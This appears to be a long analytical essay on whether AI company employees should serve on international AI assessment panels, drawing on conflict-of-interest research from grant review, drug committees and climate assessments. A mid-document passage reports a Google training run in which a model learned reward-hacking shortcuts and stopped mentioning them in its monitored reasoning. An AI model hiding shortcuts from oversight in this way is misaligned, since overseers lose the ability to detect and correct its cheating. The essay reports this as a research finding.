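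Researchers have looked more closely at social media, where companies also control most of the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry that the scientists could have disclosed, through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these papers did not mention them. A small group of scientists with long-standing company relationships had most of these ties. Undisclosed ties were also common among the papers' reviewers and editors.

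Papers with industry ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a similar pattern in work on misinformation, where many researchers studied ways for users to label false stories. This research can be useful, but it encourages people to think that users, rather than the platform, are responsible for stopping the spread of false stories.

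The same paper compares this to the tobacco industry's support for research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and the research was worth doing, but it drew attention away from cigarettes. A company researcher on an AI panel could similarly draw colleagues' attention away from faults in how developers train models by talking accurately and at length about criminals who misuse them.

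The social media findings also have an innocent explanation. Scientists who need a platform's data will study whatever the data cover, and they may have chosen their topic before they approached the company. The findings are still troubling for a panel, because a biased choice of topics is much harder to spot than an incorrect figure.

It is less clear whether company ties change what AI researchers conclude. People who think they do often cite evidence from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on language-processing research, cites an analysis of nutrition studies. Studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely than those with no industry funding to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. This suggests that the effect can be large, but AI developers may differ from the companies that fund nutrition studies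 in how they fund research and what they want from it.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted the ways industry can capture AI regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The mechanisms include scholars drawing high salaries from big technology companies while publishing under a university's name. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists chose to report, so it is better evidence that these mechanisms occur than of how often they do.

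*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article on how to base AI policy on science, written by 17 experts of the kind who advise governments. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together.ai. The paper considers it a red flag that people with undisclosed industry ties were among those asking for more evidence before governments pass far-reaching rules.

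Readers should have known about those ties. But the other 12 experts also signed the article, so company money can't be the only reason people hold its views. It is easy to find professors who want more evidence before a government acts.

### When companies block research and when they publish it

The best-known dispute over a company's control of AI research dates from December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from training data. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors. She set conditions for doing so, and her employment ended. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper had ignored too much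 relevant work to meet the company's standard. The paper came out in March 2021.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, reportedly told colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. The company responded that it had widened the scope of its economic research.

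Both disputes are evidence of employer control, but by the scientists' own accounts they are also evidence that a salary doesn't always override a scientist's judgement. Gebru lost her job after she resisted her managers' demand, and Cunningham resigned. But their departures may make selection bias worse, because if critics leave, the researchers still available for an international panel will be more comfortable with the company than the original staff were.

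Companies sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training error at Google. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, and a model may learn to earn the reward through a shortcut, such as tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

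*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a model that learned to mention its shortcuts less often. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty, it kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

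This result is awkward for any developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to keep the model safe. It came from the records of a private training run, so outsiders could not have found it on their own. Someone at Google noticed it, analysed it and got permission to publish it.

The disclosure did Google little harm, however. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. The result also supports Google's normal practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A disclosure that reduced sales or made regulation more likely would be better evidence of openness. Outsiders also cannot tell how many awkward results stayed private. Google was the employer in the Gebru dispute as well, so its record suggests that developers suppress some bad news but not all of it.

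### What medical grant review can teach an AI panel

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studies committees of scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, to see whether biased experts can still be useful. It concludes that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about work in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of their bias.

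An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method in detail. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She could not simply compare applicants who had close reviewers with those who had none, because good scientists get more citations and also write better applications.

Li got around this by comparing applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years, do most of the initial reviews and attend every discussion, while temporary members come in as needed and have less influence. The applicants she compared were about equally good on paper, so if those cited by more permanent members did better, the likely reason was those members' influence.

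Li also needed to assess the quality of every application, including the rejected ones. NIH expects so much preliminary work that scientists often apply with research that is nearly finished, and they tend to publish it whether or not they get the grant. She therefore judged each application by the citations this research later received.

The draft covers 93,558 applications. Each additional permanent committee member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, or 0.7 percentage points. Li attributed most of this to bias, meaning a preference for close applicants unrelated to the quality of their work. But committees also responded over 50% more strongly to an application's quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants like any others, about 2,500 decisions would have changed and the funded research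 would have earned 2–3% fewer citations.

These effects are small, and the differences between committees were much larger. In the worst quarter of committees, better applications were less likely to get funding. The overall quality of a committee may matter more than whether a few of its members are close to the work.

Li measured shared outlook rather than financial interest, so her results have limited bearing on company researchers. NIH barred an applicant's colleagues, co-authors and advisers from the discussion and the vote. A Google DeepMind scientist assessing a Google model is in much the same position as one of those colleagues, so Li's results don't cover that case. The reviewers she studied are more like a professor who often cites a developer's papers and finds its approach exciting. The study therefore supports keeping opinionated specialists on a panel more strongly than it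 supports admitting a developer's staff.

NIH reviewers could also tell the committee everything they knew about an application, whereas a company researcher's contract may forbid them from telling an AI panel everything they know. Li could use citations to check the committees' decisions years later, but an AI panel that warns of a rare disaster may never find out whether it was right.

Reviewers are sometimes harsher on work closer to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites a blinded experiment that found this. The reviewers may have seen the applicants as rivals or been better at spotting mistakes.

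Li thought bias could still do harm, despite her results. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she worried that it could discourage newcomers from entering a clubby field. She also said it is hard to tell experts that "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest".

### What drug committees can teach it

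Financial interest is easier to study at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compares members' votes with the interests they had reported. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

The FDA advisory committee members were outside experts, not employees of the drug's maker, and most had no financial ties to report. In a press release about the study *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the Milbank Quarterly said that about 13% of people at the median meeting had a reported conflict. Consulting was the most common conflict (34% of the total), followed by ownership interests (25%) and paid speaking (19%).

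Pham-Kanter reported odds ratios, which compare a member's odds of voting favourably with those of a member who has no ties. The last column below converts them into percentages, assuming a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | About 54% |
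| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | About 60% |
| On an advisory board, only for the sponsor | 4.97 | About 83% |

She later estimated the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

Scientists who took money from several companies showed no detectable difference in voting from those who took none. Ties to a single firm are riskier, and a company researcher usually has this kind, since nearly all their income comes from their employer. A salary is also worth far more than a speaker's fee. If the results carry over to AI at all, one would expect employees judging their own employer's product to show at least as much bias as the academics with ties to a single firm.

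Pham-Kanter also found no detectable bias among members who had ties only to a sponsor's competitors. This is mildly reassuring about the UN panel's brief on OpenAI's accident, since the panel included employees of two of OpenAI's rivals. The finding applies less to the member from Microsoft, which is both a rival of OpenAI and an investor in it.

The figures don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A drug company that wants advisers will probably choose scientists who already think well of its product, and this might explain much of the result for advisory boards. Readers of a panel's report may not care whether a member's bias came from money or from selection, but whoever writes the panel's rules should, because making a member give up the income wouldn't change an opinion they held before they received it.

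Results from other studies of the same committees differ. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval.

Cooper and Golec also studied what happened after the US Congress passed a law that effectively excluded committee members with conflicts of interest. They report that members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased. The law was probably meant to make committees more independent of drug companies, but it seems to have made them easier to convince. One possible reason is that people who have worked with companies know where to look for weaknesses in a company's data. This is the best evidence from these committees that exclusion can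 backfire, though it comes from a single change in the law.

Scientists with more expertise are often also the ones with conflicts of interest. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy that examined the committees for the FDA, found that standing members with more expertise were more likely to hold waivers for financial conflicts. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) calls this the "shared pool" dilemma, because government and industry want advice from the same people. This overlap makes the voting studies harder to interpret, since members with and without conflicts may also differ in how much they know.

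*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether committee members' financial ties affected their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at meetings. Speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to favour the product, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. Some of them presumably came to support it. An AI panel that hears company researchers only as witnesses should therefore still expect some one-sided testimony.

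Biased votes don't necessarily change a committee's decision. A 2006 analysis found that more than a quarter of FDA committee members had ties to industry, yet removing their votes would not have changed the result of any of the 221 meetings it covered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. This is less reassuring for a body like the UN panel, which works by consensus, because nobody can work out afterwards how a paragraph would have read if one of its 40 members had not objected.

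Drug committees also differ from AI panels in scope. An FDA committee member votes on one product, so it is obvious which vote helps the sponsor, whereas the Safety Report and the UN panel mostly describe whole fields of research. The EU panel's alerts about individual models are more like FDA votes, but the EU bars providers' staff from voting on them.

### How much bias would cancel out the benefit?

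A simple model can show how knowledge and bias trade off. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a panel has to estimate how often a safeguard fails. The outsiders lack a fact that only the company has, so they all make the same error, typically of size *t*, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Adding more outsiders doesn't help, because they all lack the same fact. The insiders know the fact but shade their answer by *b* in the company's favour. If the panel gives the insiders' answer a weight of *w* and the outsiders' answer the rest, then

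expected squared error = (1 − *w*)²*t*² + *w*²*b*²

Suppose *t* is 10, so a panel without insiders has an expected squared error of 100. If insiders get a weight of 0.1 and skew their answers by 20, the error is 0.81 × 100 + 0.01 × 400, or 85. The panel does better with the insiders even though they are twice as far from the truth as the outsiders. Including them shrinks the outsiders' mistake by a tenth, and at such a low weight their bias adds only 4 to the squared error.

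| Weight of insiders | Error if *b* = 10 | Error if *b* = 20 | Error if *b* = 40 | Inclusion stops helping at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82 | 85 | 97 | *b* ≈ 44 |
| 0.25 | 63 | 81 | 156 | *b* ≈ 26 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 125 | 425 | *b* ≈ 17 |

In this model, giving insiders a little influence is fairly safe even if they are very biased. Giving them half the say is riskier, because it halves the error if their bias is small but more than quadruples it if their bias is large. Nobody knows the real values for an AI panel. The drug studies can't provide a value for *b*, because they measured how often people voted for a product, not how far their estimates were from the truth.

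The weight given to company employees' views is also hard to control. Six company employees on a panel of 40 hold 15% of the seats. But if only one panel member has trained a frontier model, the others may accept whatever that person says about training, and that person's views could carry well over half the weight on that subject.

The model also assumes that the outsiders' error is unrelated to the insiders' bias. If outsiders rely on papers that companies chose to publish, both groups may be wrong in the same direction. With *t* = 10, *b* = 20 and *w* = 0.1, the panel would then be off by 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, for a squared error of 121, compared with 100 without insiders. Insiders would then help only if they were less biased than the published evidence.

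Selective silence is harder to detect. Suppose the outsiders are off by 10 on every question, and half of their mistakes make the company look worse than it is, while the other half make it look better. An insider corrects the first half and keeps quiet about the rest. The insider never says anything false, and the average squared error falls from 100 to 50, which looks like a large improvement. But the outsiders' mistakes used to cancel out across the report, and now the remaining ones all favour the company, which biases the report in its favour by 5 on average.

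The formula also leaves out trust. A more accurate report is of little use if governments dismiss it because someone who works for an AI developer helped write it.

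## Does excluding company staff make an assessment trusted and independent?

Excluding company staff probably makes some readers trust an assessment more, though nobody seems to have tested this on an AI panel. Exclusion does less to make the assessment independent, because its writers still depend on evidence that companies produce.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

People who argue about trust in an assessment often mean different things by "trust". Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, studied when scientific advice on the environment and development influences decisions, and identified three qualities that matter. Advice is credible if its evidence and arguments are technically sound. It is relevant (they wrote "salient") if it helps with the choices decision-makers face. It is legitimate if people see the process behind it as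 unbiased and fair to those with different interests and values. They found that improving one of these qualities usually weakens the others.

Company researchers on a panel may create this kind of trade-off. They can make a report more credible by correcting technical mistakes, and more relevant by pointing to problems that will matter next year. But they can also make it look less legitimate, because they work for the companies being assessed. Both sides of the debate can therefore sincerely claim to be protecting trust.

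Technical errors make a report less credible whoever wrote it, and people outside AI companies can catch some of them. In its July 2026 report, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945 in the summary, but with those of 1940 in the main text. It also describes a rise in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, from 20–30 to 423, as a "1,000% surge", when the increase was at least 1,300%. The panel included six company employees and still missed these errors, which a careful editor with more than six weeks would probably have caught.

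### What surveys and experiments show

In *Trust and Mistrust in Americans' Views of Scientific Experts* (2019), the Pew Research Center asked 4,464 American adults what affects their trust in research findings. Of those surveyed, 58% said they trust findings less if an industry group funded the research. But 57% said they trust findings more if the researchers make their data public, and 52% if an independent committee has reviewed the work. Public data and independent review might therefore restore some of the trust lost through an industry tie.

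People don't always react as they predict they will, so experiments are more useful. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, had 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how well designed each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health, or didn't mention funding.

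The doctors' odds of having confidence in the results were 29% lower when the summary named a company as the funder than when it named no funder. If half of the doctors would otherwise have been confident, about 42% would be confident after seeing the company's name. They marked down well-designed and badly designed trials alike, which suggests that readers who learn of a company tie will discount good evidence along with bad. But a trial's design mattered more than its funding. The odds that doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were three times as high after a very rigorous trial as after a moderately rigorous one.

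A company has more control over a trial it pays for than over a panel where its employee holds one of 40 seats. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the case of a mixed panel. Participants judged hypothetical research collaborations with different combinations of partners. Including a company clearly made them see the partnership more negatively and made them less willing to accept its research as a legitimate source of knowledge. A few company members might therefore make a panel seem somewhat less legitimate, even if professors far outnumber them.

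Survey evidence about AI is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, and slightly fewer had that confidence in technology companies. Respondents had the least confidence in Facebook. The survey predates ChatGPT, and people may trust a company to build AI without trusting it to judge AI.

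AI researchers also trust some companies more than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 of them and found that they had a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public's interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook or Chinese technology companies. If those opinions have lasted, a panel might lose more trust by appointing someone from Meta (formerly Facebook) than someone from Microsoft.

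A membership rule can only affect readers who know about it, and public descriptions of the assessments make it unlikely that readers will. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says the UN panel's members serve "independent of any government, institution or company". The UK government describes the 2025 Safety Report as the work of "a diverse group of academics" and denies any industry influence. Someone who read only these two descriptions would think that neither report had authors who worked for companies.

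### Whose trust is at stake?

Governments that can't do their own assessment need one most. According to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, the UN panel's co-chairs want its report to serve all governments, including those outside the few countries that develop AI. A government with no AI industry can seldom check a technical claim, so it has to judge the report largely by who wrote it and how they wrote it.

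For such a government, a report by American companies' employees may look like those companies judging themselves. But a report by professors from the same few rich countries might not seem much fairer, because nationality can affect legitimacy as much as employment does. At the launch in July, a Canadian reporter of Filipino descent told the co-chairs, one Canadian and one Filipino, that this was "the most represented I've ever felt" in a panel, according to the United Nations transcript.

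Many governments also can't easily find out which findings come from companies. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its full report only in English and French. The summary is available in all six official UN languages but has no references, so an official who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish can't trace a claim to its source.

Governments with large AI industries have their own experts and can call the companies directly. Including company employees has not clearly made these governments more willing to accept an assessment. The United States voted against the UN panel's members although four of them worked for American companies. Ressa said the panel's report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it avoided policy recommendations.

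Companies also have to take a report seriously to act on it. A reporter asked the co-chairs what they would do if technology companies and governments ignored the panel. Ressa answered that citizens could pressure their governments, and Bengio said that other people were making recommendations. Neither suggested that having company employees on the panel would help.

Including company staff might help a little, because a developer would find it awkward to dismiss a report that its own scientist had signed. The panel's finding that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill" would also be more persuasive if employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had accepted it. Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on". However, members did not have to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether those three employees accepted this one. The panel's disclaimer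 also says that the report does not represent the views of any organisation a member belongs to, so Meta can disown the whole report without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

### How many references come from companies?

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on any reference "published by a for-profit AI company", and on any paper with more than half its authors from such a company. Readers can therefore count how many of a section's references come from industry. The table counts each reference once per row, however often it appears, and includes references in boxes, tables and figures. The cyberattack count covers the text from the description of a typical attack to the end of the section.

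| Part of the 2026 Safety Report | References | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 87 | 32 | 37% |
| Table of recent cyber threats, within that section | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Biological and chemical risks | 81 | 18 | 22% |
| Graph of AI test scores, within that section | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Some of the 32 cyberattack references marked with an asterisk appear to come from security companies rather than AI developers. Even so, the report took over a third of its evidence on cyberattacks from industry, although none of its writers worked for a developer.

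The company references are concentrated in a few places. Bengio and colleagues cite four sources for the claim that hackers linked to governments use AI, and all four have the asterisk that marks company references. Their only source for the claim that an attacker automated 80–90% of an intrusion comes from the developer whose model the attacker used. By contrast, three of the four sources on why AI systems still fail at long attacks are independent, and so are all three on challenges for policymakers.

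The section on biological and chemical risks has a lower share of company references, but one of its most important findings comes from a company. Anthropic reported an "uplift study", which measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Its models gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for steps in acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier studies had found little or no effect. Outsiders can test a model's knowledge more easily than they can run an uplift study. The best-known result from a knowledge test, in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, has no asterisk marking it as company work.

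The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't mark company sources. Of its 386 references, 20 (about 5%) name an AI company as author or publisher. Ten of these are in a passage on open-source AI and are mostly cited to show that a particular model exists. The count is a minimum because the reference list doesn't give authors' employers. For example, the count excludes the paper in which Meta's researchers introduced LLaMA. The 5% can't be compared with the figures for the Safety Report because the counting rules differ and the Panel covers a much wider range of subjects.

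A few of the 20 are cited for claims that deserved more caution. The panel writes that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75% of their new code. Its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive about a Google Cloud event, so it seems to have applied one company's figure to the whole industry. Its source for the worldwide growth in AI use is a statement OpenAI issued while raising $110 billion from investors, when it had strong reason to emphasise its popularity.

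An assessment can also use company evidence second-hand. The panel cites the Safety Report for the news that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI first announced those results. When one assessment cites another, readers no longer see the original source or any caveats that came with it.

### The UN panel's account of Claude Mythos

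Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of it through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. In a box on the model, the UN panel reported that advanced models had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. It also reported that a model had written working attacks on Linux, and that the newest models scored 83.1% on the CyberGym test, up from 66.6% for the previous generation.

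The panel gives no reference for any of those four claims. Elsewhere in the box, it cites Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, a blog post by Mozilla's engineers about using Mythos on Firefox, and, on biological and other physical threats, an update from the Safety Report's team. Mozilla has used Mythos directly and didn't make it, but it got the model from Anthropic.

Within days, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticized the box's sources as a "closed circle" of interested parties. It also complained that the panel had ignored AISLE, a security company that used eight freely downloadable models in April to reproduce the bugs Anthropic had showcased. The post gets the box's references slightly wrong, listing a second Anthropic page that the panel cites elsewhere and leaving out the Safety Report update.

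The blog also goes too far when it calls the OpenBSD claim "disproven" because a weaker model could recover the attack. Anthropic had already announced the flaw by then, and finding an unknown flaw is usually harder than reproducing a published one. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The panel was right to take Mythos seriously, but it did not mention that the subject was disputed, even though its mandate is to document scientific disagreement.

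The Safety Report handled similar evidence better. It says that "one AI developer reported" the automated intrusion, so readers know the claim came from a company. The UN panel wrote that a model "uncovered" the OpenBSD flaw, as if the panel had established this itself. Officials then made the evidence sound even stronger. Ressa told reporters that "the facts are there" in the Mythos box. In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, called the realities set out in the report "independently verified". Nothing in the panel's report suggests that the panel tested Mythos or had anyone else do so.

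### Can a panel criticise developers' evidence and still use it?

In their article for Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues accept the UN panel's warning about developers testing their own models, but they object that the panel then relies on such evidence without explaining how it corrects for this. They think independence also depends on "whose evidence is admitted and how its provenance is weighed".

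Their objection is strongest on test scores. The panel takes its scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning, from a ranking by Scale AI, which sells data to developers and in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. The objection is weaker on their other example, the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. That estimate comes from METR, which needs developers' cooperation to test some models early but designs and runs its own tests.

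The objection would still apply if all six company employees left the UN panel, because the remaining members would have the same evidence. It also applies to the Safety Report, but less strongly, because the report marks company sources.

The panel could fairly say that on some questions the only data come from companies. Only a developer can search its users' conversations for signs that hackers are misusing its model. Uplift studies on weapons are expensive, and Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders who run or publish one risk breaking national security laws or arms treaties. If the writers ignored company evidence on these subjects, governments would learn almost nothing about them. But this doesn't excuse the Mythos box, because AISLE's results had been public for over two months when the panel published its report.

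Labelling sources takes little effort, and the Safety Report shows that it can work on a large scale. However, its rule for marking company research with an asterisk has gaps. The rule does not cover funding, so a university paper that a developer paid for gets no asterisk. For example, the report cites without an asterisk an uplift study part-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, which it describes as an AI industry consortium. The writers also make mistakes in applying the rule. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

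A label can also mislead readers about how much to doubt a claim. If they react like the doctors in Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment, they will discount all company research by a similar amount. But a company's report that its own safeguards failed is more credible than a report that they worked, unless the failure also makes its product sound impressive. Readers would learn more from a short explanation in the text than from an asterisk in the reference list, and officials who read only the summary would still see the explanation.

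A panel can also give more weight to results that outsiders have repeated. Outside tests can make AI look more dangerous than the company's own tests did. According to Bengio and colleagues, third parties have reportedly got some models to show greater hacking abilities than testing before release had found. But a panel can't wait for outsiders to confirm everything. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so in April and May most independent researchers could not have repeated the company's results on it.

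The blog flyingpenguin proposes a strict rule that "no capability claim enters a UN scientific assessment on vendor citation alone". This rule would have kept out the claim about OpenBSD until someone checked it. But it would also keep out most evidence on models that only the company can use, and those are the models governments most need warning about.

A better approach is to split a company's claim into parts and look for the best evidence on each. Anyone with the right skills can check whether the OpenBSD flaw exists, but in April only Anthropic and its partners could know how much human help the model had needed to find it. AISLE's work addresses whether attackers could do similar things with models they can already download. The UN panel could have reported all of this in a few sentences, with or without company employees among its members.

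### What membership rules can control

A membership rule determines who can vote, object to a sentence or argue for a source when the panel meets in private. One passage in the UN panel's report suggests why this could matter. It praises an AI health assistant that was 93% accurate in sorting patients, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The passage names neither the product nor the country, but its reference is a trade magazine article about an assistant from the health business of Sberbank, which employs panel member Andrei Neznamov. The assistant runs on Sberbank's GigaChat model.

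The panel also lists GigaChat among the world's open models, and Sber's AI Journey conference among the places where developers and governments already talk. Outsiders can't tell who suggested these, and it may not have been Neznamov. All three might belong in the report on their merits. Still, "foreign" is a strange word for a UN report, because it only makes sense from the point of view of the country that made the product. A ban on company employees would have removed the member with the most obvious reason to promote that product.

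Professors can promote their own work too. The panel's figure on why AI writes fluent text more easily than true text comes from an article that panel member Bernhard Schölkopf co-wrote. The panel credits him by name under the figure, but readers have to follow a reference to discover that the health assistant is Sber's.

A membership rule doesn't cover everyone who works on a report. UN employees can't be members of the panel, yet it lists nine UN staff as "rapporteurs", including people from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, without explaining what they did. Three more people, from the United Nations University, helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel on content, which gives some protection. A company could similarly lend staff or computing power to a panel that bars its employees from membership.

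Excluding company staff also cannot change what companies publish. Forty professors with no industry ties would have had the same Anthropic announcement to work with, and they would still have had to decide whether to write that a model found a 27-year-old flaw or that Anthropic says it did.

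## How do climate, ozone and cancer assessments treat industry scientists?

Assessments in other fields had to decide whether to include industry scientists long before AI assessments did, and three of the best known adopted different rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets oil company employees write chapters. The technology panel of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, relies on engineers from companies with a stake in the chemicals it assesses. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, lets some scientists with conflicts of interest join the discussion but not the decision.

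| May an industry employee... | Climate | Ozone | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| write text? | Yes | Yes | Only on exposure, as an "invited specialist" |
| lead a chapter or committee? | Yes | Yes | No |
| help decide the conclusions? | Yes, unless they have to step out | Yes, unless they have to step out | No |
| keep their declaration of interests private? | Usually | No | Partly, because IARC publishes a summary |

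### Climate: company employees as authors

The IPCC (2011) approved its conflict-of-interest policy in November 2011 and last amended it in August 2024. The policy covers the IPCC's leaders, the coordinating lead authors and lead authors responsible for a report's content, the review editors and the professional staff who support them. It does not cover outside reviewers.

Before they start work, authors fill in a form listing their paid work, research support, investments, patents, expert testimony, unpaid posts and who pays for their IPCC travel. Only current interests count. These include a pending job application, but not a job that has ended unless it could reasonably affect what the author does now.

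Each working group's bureau, a small elected leadership team, reads its authors' forms. It can refer difficult cases to a committee of IPCC leaders and two legal experts from UN agencies. An author can resolve a conflict by, for example, selling shares or stepping out of certain discussions. If nothing resolves the conflict, the author normally can't serve. The committee can make an exception for someone who offers a "unique contribution", but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. Everything else on the forms stays confidential, and the secretariat destroys it five years after the assessment cycle ends.

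The IPCC's policy treats a strongly held view as bias, which the panel manages by choosing authors with different views and affiliations. A conflict of interest exists where someone "could secure a direct and material gain" from what a report says. Under this wording, a bureau could decide that an oil company's economist has a strong view but no conflict, because his salary may be the same whatever his chapter concludes. But the policy also defines a conflict as any interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity, and a salary from an oil company could easily fit that definition.

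In 2011, the IPCC had a dispute over an author from an environmental group. Its press release for a special report on renewable energy opened with the claim that renewables could supply almost 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from a scenario that Greenpeace had commissioned, the most optimistic of the four that the report analysed in depth. Sven Teske, a Greenpeace employee, had helped develop the scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. Critics complained that the IPCC had let him review his own work and had let Greenpeace dictate the headline, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011).

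The working group's co-chair, the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, replied in *Different views ensure IPCC balance* that the German Aerospace Center had carried out the study and a peer-reviewed journal had published it. The chapter's authors had considered 164 scenarios and chosen the four as a team. In the lowest of the four, renewables supplied only 15% of energy. Edenhofer also pointed out that the literature leading experts assess will often include their own papers. An IPCC spokesman told The Washington Times (2011) that Teske was one of nine lead authors, working under two coordinating lead authors.

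This is a good defence of the report, which did not endorse any level of renewables. It is less convincing on how the scenario became so prominent. Teske's study was one of 164 in the literature, then one of four selected in a process he could take part in, and then the only one in the opening of the press release. If he had recused himself from that selection, critics would have had much less to complain about, and the chapter would have lost very little of his expertise. The IPCC had no disclosure form at the time. Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy at the May 2011 session that accepted the report's summary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011), but the form came later.

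In 2017, Greenpeace took the other side of a similar argument when its international office and 107 other organisations asked the IPCC to reconsider its authors for a report on 1.5°C of global warming, according to Geoengineering Monitor. Global Policy Forum's *ExxonMobil and SaudiAramco to write intergovernmental report on impacts of global warming* (2017) reproduces the letter, which objected to two authors who were senior employees of those companies. Greenpeace could defend both positions under the IPCC's definition, since an oil company has far more money at stake in a climate report than a campaign group does. But a campaign group also benefits when a report supports its cause.

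The 1.5°C report, published in 2018, found that limiting warming to that level would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050. Whatever the oil company authors argued for in meetings, they did not prevent this conclusion, which was very bad for oil companies.

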